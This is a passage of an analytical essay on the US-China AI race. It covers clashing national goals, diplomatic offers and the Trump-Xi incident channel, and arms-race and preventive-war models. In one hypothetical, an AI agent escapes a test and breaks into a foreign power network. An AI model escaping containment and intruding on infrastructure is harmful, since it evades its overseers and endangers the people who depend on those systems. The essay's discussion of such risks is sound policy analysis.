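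Even on a single measure, a deal is possible if one side wants a lead and the other only wants to avoid falling too far behind. Both can be satisfied if the smallest lead the first side needs is no larger than the largest lag the second can tolerate. For example, if American cyber defenders needed a four-month lead and China could tolerate an eight-month lag, any gap between four and eight months would suit both. Neither government has published the lead it needs or the lag it could tolerate, so nobody knows whether such a gap exists.

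Governments with absolute goals can still compete for supplies. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, cites an estimate that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the most advanced chips. If two countries each need a million chips in a year when factories can make only a million and a half, at least one will miss its target.

Two goals clash logically if no outcome would satisfy both. They clash practically if both could succeed in principle but a shortage, a law or the other side's decisions prevent it. They clash only verbally if the conflict disappears once it is clear what each government would count as reaching its goal.

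### American dominance and China's 2030 aim

America's AI Action Plan opens with a test under which the United States wins by having the largest AI ecosystem. China wants to be a major, or possibly the primary, centre of AI innovation by 2030. If the State Council meant "a major centre", both countries could reach their goals, because the United States could have the largest ecosystem and China one of the main ones. If it meant "the primary centre", they could not both succeed on any measure that both accept.

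Trump set a stricter test in his statement above the plan's introduction by calling for "unchallenged" dominance. China also wants its AI to be world-leading overall, and a country that achieved this would be a challenger even if it ranked second. In the terms used above, Trump's *m* is large and China's *k* is small. These two goals are logically incompatible whichever translation of "centre" is right, but China's target of a trillion-yuan industry does not conflict with anything in the American documents.

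Even the goals that the two countries could share clash in practice, because the United States restricts the chips that China could use to reach them. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden.

### American exports and European sovereignty

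Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, wants to ensure "that the world continues to run on American technology" (White House, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). The programme to export the American AI stack had attracted 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the government chose 19 companies to anchor 33 groups of exporters (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026).

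European spending on these products is a success by Rubio's standard, but the European Commission wants Europe to depend less on them. The EU estimates that it spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, mostly proprietary American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty push balancing autonomy with openness*.

The two goals could still both succeed in theory. In the version of David Sacks's test that Kahl and Mitre quote, the United States is winning if 80% of the world uses the American tech stack. The other 20% could include a small European stack alongside the Chinese one.

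The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act gives a better idea of how large the clash would be. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) describes the proposal's four levels of assurance for cloud services and gives the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would need each.

| Level | Main requirement added at this level | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU company or subsidiary hosts the data on servers in the EU | About 70% |
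| 2 | No foreign country can get at the data or switch off the service | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign country or company controls the provider | Under 10% |
| 4 | No foreign country controls the provider's components and products | About 1% |

European subsidiaries of American companies could probably meet most of the requirements for level 1. Level 2 is harder for them because the CLOUD Act, an American law, lets investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad, and American sanctions can oblige a company to cut off a customer. Only levels 3 and 4 are designed to exclude foreign-controlled companies, and even there a public body could hire one if it had no adequate alternative.

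The French cloud company OVHcloud has estimated that to reach a competitive size, it needs governments to reserve 15% of Europe's public procurement for European companies. The top two levels would cover about 11% at most. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European stack.

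The clash is therefore practical, and fairly small under the Commission's draft of the law. It would grow if Europeans defined sovereignty more strictly. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want the act to give Europe greater control over essential technologies and help its companies compete globally. For any single contract, the goals already contradict each other, because a ministry cannot keep its files with an American-controlled provider and also keep them beyond American control.

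### Gulf data centres and American security terms

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. The chips would fill a little over 0.9 GW of data centres at the ratio of chips to power in Humain's latest plan with Nvidia. That is a substantial amount for a country whose 2019 vision for AI contained no figures. QAI, Qatar's national AI company, can have 100,000 of the chips. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

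The department adds that the deal secures America's status as "the world's leading SI power", so the same chips count towards both countries' goals. Sacks had likewise cited the need "to win the AI race" in May 2025 to justify sending chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

The United States and Qatar can disagree about control. Qatar has to accept American rules on who may enter the buildings, who may use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. Strict rules limit whom Qatar can sell to, while loose ones could let Chinese companies rent the chips and narrow the American lead. Washington has not always bargained hard. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got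 for relaxing its controls on the UAE in July.

This clash is practical, and manageable while both sides profit. The UAE's aim of becoming "the world leader in AI by 2031" contradicts the US aim of dominance only in its wording, since the same strategy rules out leading in every technology.

### British ambitions and American suppliers

Britain can be an AI maker and still buy most of its AI from American companies, because a country can make one layer of the AI stack and import the others. Späth argues that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spent. Other states can only choose between forms of what he calls "managed dependency". Britain's plan to become indispensable in a few areas is one such form, so it is logically consistent with relying on American suppliers.

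The practical risk is that a foreign supplier cuts off access. DigiconAsia reported that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered an American AI company to cut foreign nationals off from its most capable models. A country can stockpile oil or spare parts for an emergency, but not answers from a model that runs in someone else's data centre. A British company that had built its product on those models would therefore have faced disruption the same day.

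Britain hopes to be safer if others also depend on it, but the Netherlands is a discouraging precedent. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the world's machines for printing the circuits on advanced chips, a stronger position than any British company has in AI. But the machines contain American components, and Späth describes how the United States threatened to withhold them to make the Dutch government refuse export licences for China. Being indispensable brought the Netherlands a lot of income but did not let it set its own export policy.

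British ministers have not chosen between two possible meanings of "AI superpower": a country that others cannot coerce, or a country with excellent researchers and many start-ups. Britain's reliance on American models conflicts with the first meaning but not the second.

### Whether China and the United States are on different paths

Kahl argues that the United States and China are "not converging on the same path to AI leadership". American companies lead in frontier models and computing power, while China is stronger at putting AI into machines. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast interview, he imagines the United States selling AI as a service to most of the world while China dominates in turning AI into industrial capacity. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in part of the field and neither wins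 outright.

Formally, this is the case in which the measures differ and the inequality does no harm. Späth disagrees about the two largest powers. He considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for them, as in an election where the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. He thinks the best models, the most computing power and the best researchers will largely decide which of them dominates the world. He argues that less advanced AI will be good enough for everyone else, because freely available models have caught up with the most advanced ones within months.

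China's ninefold lead in installing industrial robots supports Kahl's division of the field into separate parts, at least for now, because China gained that lead without having the best models. The division would no longer hold if the best models could design and run factories by themselves, because a lead in models would then bring a lead in manufacturing.

A bigger problem with using Kahl's argument to show that the goals are compatible is that he describes where each country is likely to lead, not what each country wants. The two countries could end up leading in different areas even if both were trying to lead in all of them. China wants its own high-end chips and world-leading AI "overall", so it has not agreed to leave computing power to the Americans. American strategists do not plan to leave factories to China either. Kahl and Mitre themselves recommend tax credits and grants to close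 the gap in industrial AI.

### Five races instead of one

Kahl and Jim Mitre divide the contest into five races. The last is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

| Race | What success means | Could both countries succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The most capable models | No, only one can be ahead |
| National security | A decisive military and intelligence advantage | No |
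| The economy | Higher productivity across the country | Yes |
| The global tech stack | Most of the world uses one's technology | No, because market shares add up to 100% |
| The bottom | Neither side cuts corners on safety | Yes, and neither can be safe alone |

Whether dividing the AI race into five makes peace easier depends on what a government wants. A government content to lead in some races has more chances to succeed, and it can trade a loss in one for a win in another. If a government wants to lead in all of them, each extra race makes failure more likely. For example, if the United States had an 80% chance of winning each of the first four races, and the results were independent, its chance of winning all four would be only about 41%. Unchallenged dominance requires leading in every race, so pursuing it creates more points of conflict with five races than with one.

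The races also affect each other, as the American dispute over selling chips to China showed. Kahl warns that such sales could help Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly weaker AI around the world.

The United States and China could most easily avoid competing with each other in poorer countries. Kahl says American companies follow the market to rich or populous countries, while China subsidises data centres, power and roads in places where private investors see too few customers. That could leave each side with its own customers. But Kahl wants the United States to use public money to compete for the poorer countries as well, because he thinks the AI they adopt will affect their politics and whom they listen to. If Washington took his advice, the two powers would compete there too, and a country like Nigeria would probably get better offers from both.

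## What governments have said about the time after the race

The United States and China already court countries such as Nigeria, and neither has to win the race to keep its promises to them. A settlement for the time after the race would need to go beyond these promises and set out what the loser should accept, who shares the benefits, and how to either limit what the winner may do or keep the two sides equal. None of the main governments appears to have published such terms. The fullest descriptions of how the race might end come from people outside government.

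### China's offer to other countries

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the Biden administration tightened its controls on chips. The initiative's central principle is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies", calls for developing countries to have a bigger voice, and supports talks at the United Nations about a new institution to govern AI.

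This is the closest any of these governments has come to proposing parity, but an equal right to build AI would not make countries equal in AI. Nigeria would have the same right as the United States to train a frontier model but could not afford to. The principle would help China more, because China has the money and the engineers but not the best chips. Applied consistently, it would rule out American export controls. It would also count against China's own 2025 restrictions on exports of rare earths, minerals that many electronics makers need.

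Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan for global AI governance in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump launched the American AI action plan. The Chinese plan calls for more data centres and networks in poorer countries, sharing of open-source software, common technical standards and training. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A Chinese vice foreign minister described the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa and Germany, though attending did not commit them to joining.

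In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries use AI. The assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution is not binding, so governments could support it without taking on any legal obligations.

China's proposals would let poorer countries share in the benefits of AI, but they set no terms for a winner or a loser. They cover how countries should behave while AI develops and describe no final stage. They are also a bid for influence, since the host of a new organisation usually has a large say in its staff and agenda. They may still be sincere, because a government that fears American dominance has good reason to want rules that would bind the United States. Many smaller countries have the same reason.

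### America's offer, and what it rejects

The American AI Action Plan of 2025 promises the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Members would get it sooner and more cheaply than they could build their own, though some, like the UAE, have had to make concessions in return.

The alliance could outlast the race because its members would still need new chips and software. But the plan doesn't specify a place for China or limit what the United States could do to its customers once they depended on it.

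American officials have said more about the danger of losing than about what would follow the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Officials who believe this have little reason to work out what terms they would seek if the United States lost, since they expect none worth having. They might still want to offer China good terms if it loses, because a rival that expects a tolerable defeat has less reason to act desperately.

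The administration has firmly ruled out global rules as a limit on the winner. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States also asked the G20, a group of the largest economies, not to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he said its harmful elements needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call in July for shared rules and technical standards.

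Each country's position suits its place in the race. The United States, as the leader, would lose more freedom under common rules, and China gains from anything that restrains the United States. If China took the lead, both governments might well change their positions.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have made more progress on narrower problems. In May 2024 their officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this understanding. It was clear about which decision it covered but included no inspections, and it left each side free to use AI for nearly everything else, including the early-warning systems that alert leaders to a possible attack.

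Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI first came up in the two countries' trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during its eighth round of talks. American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

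At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could compete in AI but "may cooperate even more". He said they should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two leaders had agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

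Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, Beijing might think it was under attack. A call from Washington within the hour could persuade it that the break-in was an accident.

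The channel can work only if officials know when to use it and how to respond when the other side does. By mid-November neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) quotes two outside experts on the problem. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought that the two sides might start by exchanging technical information that gives away no secrets, but that distrust could slow them.

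Bessent described the talks in similarly limited terms in a speech in New York on 10 November. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. The two countries would therefore still be racing even if the dialogue succeeded completely.

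### Two accounts of the same agreements

The American and Chinese governments describe what they agreed in noticeably different ways.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Word for the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
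| Subjects | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing before release and human authority over major decisions | Risks and benefits; Xi adds misuse and human control |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of the military |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements together, and they are almost the same apart from the name they give the technology. Even if the Chinese government had agreed to call it "super intelligence", it did not use that name in its own announcement a day later. American statements about what Beijing has accepted therefore need to be checked against Chinese ones.

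The difference over military AI matters more. On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

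Bessent's two descriptions set different limits. A ship's defences can shoot at an incoming missile without a sailor approving each shot. If AI controlled those defences, this would break a rule that humans must take part in *any* military decision, but probably not a rule about *major* operations. "Involved" is also vague. It could mean that an officer chooses every target, or that a general approves a campaign and leaves the rest to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

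Xi's remarks, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), were more general. He said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions or any agreement about them.

Xi may have accepted the military point at the meeting and left it to the Americans to announce. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific promise. Xinhua's account doesn't contradict him, and official accounts of summits leave a lot out. But Beijing was willing to publish the nuclear understanding in 2024, so its silence this time suggests that the Shenzhen agreement was looser than Bessent made it sound. A joint text would settle the question, but neither government appears to have published one.

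On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, is scathing about the declaration and traces the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Although the three leaders endorsed the idea that nobody can win a nuclear war, Bessent's remark in September assumed that somebody could win the AI race outright.

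### Living with the rivalry

Chinese officials call the relationship they want a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi described it to Trump in September as one in which "cooperation is the mainstay, competition is kept within proper limits" and the two sides manage their differences. In Shenzhen they agreed to write an action plan for it.

This comes closer to a settlement than anything else in the official record between the two countries, because it describes how both could live with the result. It covers the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan, and would apply during the rivalry, without either country having to win first. It doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether US chip controls are a proper limit on China, as Washington holds, or an improper way to compete, as Beijing holds. An action plan that avoided this question would be easy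 to sign but would change little in AI.

Bessent said in his New York speech that the United States wants "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He too was describing a lasting relationship with a rival. De-risking is an ongoing task, since each new technology can create a new dependence.

The leaders have another chance to be more specific when the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi would attend. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' views and outside analysis published before the meeting, includes the heading "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone".

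The G20 summit in Miami is unlikely to produce a settlement on AI. Trump and Xi still have tariff issues to resolve, and the United States, as host, has already asked the G20 to keep out of AI governance. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that Washington had stripped the agenda of substance and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

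### An ending in which the rival gives up

Dario Amodei of Anthropic described an ending in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He called his proposal an "entente", after the alliances of the early twentieth century, and it works in stages:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its chip supply, develops AI quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.
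2. It uses AI to gain clear military superiority.
3. It shares the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support.
4. Its remaining adversaries find themselves so isolated that they do better by accepting the same bargain.

The last stage is a post-race settlement in which the losers would "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits" and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

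His proposal is more complete than the White House's plan of nine months later, which also includes an alliance and shared technology but offers no terms to the rival. Its last stage has a serious weakness, though. Once China had stopped competing, it would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing, and could do little if the coalition stopped. The coalition would also need a large enough lead to make the offer convincing, and would have to keep that lead while giving away much of what the lead produced. The precedent of 1991 is not encouraging, because Russia later turned against the arrangement that followed.

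The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars*, calling the entente a "suicide race". He leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but Tegmark argued that both sides would lose if either built artificial general intelligence, because nobody knows how to control it.

Tegmark's alternative was for countries to build "tool AI", systems that do particular jobs well and stay under human control, and to forbid other systems until someone could show they were safe. He expected the United States and China each to adopt such rules for their own sake, since neither government wants its companies to build something it cannot control. The two could then press other countries to do the same. This plan requires little trust at the start, but both governments would have to share Tegmark's fear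 and agree on where a tool ends and general intelligence begins. A government that thought it could control the technology would see the other side's restraint as a chance to get ahead.

The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone could control very powerful AI. Amodei's plan would at least give the coalition something to bargain with if it could reliably control such AI, but the size of its lead would not matter if nobody could.

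### Calls for a slower race

In 2026 the pressure to slow down came increasingly from inside the companies. In July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

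Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

The size of its lead limits how far the United States could slow down alone. In April the government's testing centre estimated that China was about eight months behind. If Chinese companies never waited and otherwise progressed at the same speed as American ones, two 90-day waits would cut the lead to two months, and a third would put China ahead. If the lag were four months, which is closer to Epoch AI's recent average for freely downloadable models, the second wait would put China ahead. To keep its lead through a slowdown lasting several generations of models,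 the United States would therefore need China to slow down too, unless it first widened that lead.

Trump has not accepted this argument. In September, during the visit when he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced the voluntary accord with six American companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning large companies were asking for rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

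Sacks's suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could handle outside tests and a 90-day wait more easily than a start-up could. But his objection is about who would benefit from the rules in the United States, and it doesn't address whether a slower race would be safer. The objection about China is harder for Amodei to answer, because American companies could agree to wait for one another and still not know whether anyone there would do the same.

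## How a missing endpoint could make conflict more or less likely

When American companies refuse to slow down because Chinese companies might not, Chinese companies can refuse for the same reason. Researchers have modelled such reactions to a rival's expected behaviour for about a century. Their models of arms races suggest that two sides without an endpoint can keep escalating indefinitely. Models of war suggest that having an endpoint can be worse than having none if both sides believe that whoever reaches it first will have complete power over the other.

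### Effort that never ends

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations about the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If *x* is the level of arms in country A and *y* the level in country B, his model is:

Rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Rate of change of *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* "fatigue", because the burden of the arms a country already has discourages it from buying more. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

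Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A eventually responds with *k*/*a* units, and B answers that response with *kl*/*ab* units. The race is stable when *ab* > *kl*, because each round of responses is then smaller than the last and both countries approach a fixed level of arms. If the reactions are stronger than the fatigue (*kl* > *ab*), both countries arm ever faster in the model. Richardson thought this could lead to war, and Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead.

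Some countries have set their targets relative to their rivals' strength. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so its target rose whenever either of those navies added battleships.

A simpler version shows what happens when both countries want a lead. Two countries cannot each be ahead of the other by *m*, but both can keep trying. In each round, a country looks at its rival's level, adds the lead it wants, and multiplies the result by a restraint factor *r*:

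New level = *r* × (rival's level + *m*)

A country with an *r* of 1 reaches its target, while one with an *r* of 0.8 stops at 80% of it, perhaps because electricity is short or voters object to the cost. The table shows the level both countries reach if they start at zero and each want a lead of 10.

| After | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 rounds | 50 | 37 | 27 |
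| 20 rounds | 200 | 79 | 39.5 |
| In the long run | No limit | 90 | 40 |

Without restraint, both countries rise by 10 in every round and never stop. With restraint they settle at *rm*/(1 − *r*), which is 40 when *r* is 0.8, since 0.8 × (40 + 10) = 40. A little less restraint makes a big difference near the top of the range. At 0.99 the countries settle at 990. (In Richardson's terms, *k* and *l* equal *r* while *a* and *b* equal 1, so his condition becomes 1 > *r*².)

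Restraint stops the climb with both countries at 40. They are level, as they were at zero, so neither has the lead of 10 it wanted.

One country can stop the climb alone, but it ends up behind. If A has a restraint factor of 0.8 and B has none, they settle at 80 and 90, which gives B the lead it wanted. A government that measures success by rank is unlikely to restrain itself alone.

The size of the desired lead, *m*, matters as much as the restraint. Doubling *m* doubles the level at which the countries settle, and American documents give no value for it. In 2022, Jake Sullivan wanted a lead "as large as possible", which sets no upper limit. Two countries that each had an absolute goal of 50, rather than a desired lead, would both stop at 50. So this kind of race continues less because it has no end date than because countries don't state how much of a lead would be enough.

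### What the equations leave out

Richardson never settled what *x* and *y* should measure. Analysts have tried military spending, warships and warheads, and the results depend on the measure. AI is even harder to measure, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, because tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore react to very different estimates of the same rival.

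Smith finds only limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan came closest to fitting them, but the pattern in their military spending broke down after 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers. Steep growth on both sides also doesn't prove that either is reacting to the other. The number of American data centres might grow just as fast if American companies were competing only with each other.

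Adding countries can make a stable race unstable. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 1.5 and a reaction of 1 to any rival. A race between two such countries is stable because the fatigue of 1.5 exceeds the reaction of 1. If a third joins and each country reacts to both of the others, the combined reaction of 2 exceeds the fatigue, and all three escalate without limit.

The equations also assume that a lead doesn't become easier to extend. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each gain makes the next one easier. AI that helps build better AI would be such a technology. The leader's dominance would then tend to grow, and its rivals would have a reason to look for another kind of weapon.

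Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes stop to think, and economists have modelled racers who plan ahead.

### When racers slow down

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) studied two players competing for a single prize that goes to the first to cross a finish line. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it were running alone, and the rival affects the winner's effort only in the first stage, if at all. A clear finish line can therefore settle a contest early.

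*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no finish line. Two firms innovate repeatedly, and their standing depends on how many more innovations one has introduced than the other. Effort improves a firm's chances, but luck also plays a part. Hörner found that the firms generally do not try hardest when they are level. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, either to regain the lead or to stop its rival from securing a durable one.

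An endless race need not mean constant maximum effort, but a comfortable lead does not guarantee calm. On Hörner's account, an American government that believed it was well ahead might push harder, hoping to get so far ahead that China could not catch up. A lead that large would work much like an endpoint, even though no one had set one.

These results depend on fine details of the models. Rasmusen's abandoned 1989 draft, *A Theory of Rivalry*, reached the intuitive result that players try hardest when they are level. His players could only be ahead, level or behind, so a leader could not extend its lead and make it durable, as Hörner's firms try to do. Real AI companies and governments can pull further ahead, so Hörner's assumption is more realistic.

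### Why a declining state might attack

The firms in Hörner's model can compete only by innovating, but states can also go to war. A state that expects to lose ground may prefer to fight before that happens, which is called a preventive attack.

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, explains how such an attack could be rational. Because war destroys things, there is always some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. But the rising state cannot bind itself now not to exploit the greater power it will have later, which is called a commitment problem. The declining state can therefore have a reason to attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

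In his model, two states dispute something worth 1 in every period. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. Four numbers decide what the declining state does:

- *q* is its chance of winning a war now.
- Δ is how much that chance will fall by the next period.
- *c* is what a war would cost it.
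- *δ* is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one.

If it attacks now, it can expect *q*/(1 − *δ*) − *c*. If it waits, the best it can hope for is to receive everything in this period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, its stronger rival will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting then. The total for waiting is 1 + *δ*[(*q* − Δ)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*]. Attacking is better when the first amount exceeds the second, which simplifies to:

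*δ*Δ/(1 − *δ*) > 1 − *q* + *c*(1 − *δ*)

The left side is larger when the coming loss of power is greater and when the future counts for more. The right side increases with the cost of war and is larger for a state that is already weak.

Suppose a state has an even chance of winning (*q* = 0.5) and its cost of war is 2. A *δ* of 0.9 makes the whole disputed stream worth 10. The state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1, either in one drop of 0.40 or in eight drops of 0.05.

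| | One drop of 0.40 | First of eight drops of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the condition | 3.6 | 0.45 |
| Right side | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value of attacking now | 3 | 3 |
| Best value of waiting | 1 | 3.25 |
| Result | Attack | Peace |

After the single large drop, the state would be too weak to gain anything by fighting, so its rival could take everything. Waiting would bring 1 now and nothing afterwards, while attacking is worth 3. With the small drops, waiting one more period is always better than attacking. The right side of the condition also rises as the state weakens, from 0.7 at the first drop to 1.05 at the last, so attacking never becomes worthwhile. The state ends up as weak as it would after the single large drop, but without a war.

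### How far the result holds

Fearon's rising state takes everything it can get once it is strong. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) applies a stricter test, under which war is unavoidable only if even the most generous promise the rising state could keep would fall short. In the example, the rising state could win 7 by fighting later (a 90% chance of 10, minus 2 in war losses), so it would never settle for less than 7. That leaves 3 for the declining state, which is worth 2.7 today. If the declining state also gets everything in the current period, it would get 3.7 by waiting and only 3 by attacking. Peace is therefore possible even with the drop of 0.40, if the rising state chooses to be generous once it is strong.

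In Powell's model, a state's decision to attack also depends on how much a war would destroy. In one version, war destroys a share *d* of everything in dispute. If the states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the declining state attacks only if the drop Δ is more than 0.25. If war would destroy half or more, no drop is large enough. A nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy at least half, so on this reasoning neither country should deliberately start one over AI.

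Small drops can also lead to an attack. If *δ* rises from 0.9 to 0.95, with everything else unchanged, the first drop of 0.05 is enough for an attack, because the left side becomes 0.95 and the right side 0.6. A patient government has more to fear from a long decline than an impatient one does. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes after a delay.

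All these models treat a state as a single rational player, and their predictions fail for some wars. They imply that a rising state should keep the peace until it is stronger. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that fought anyway.

### Why a finish line can be more dangerous

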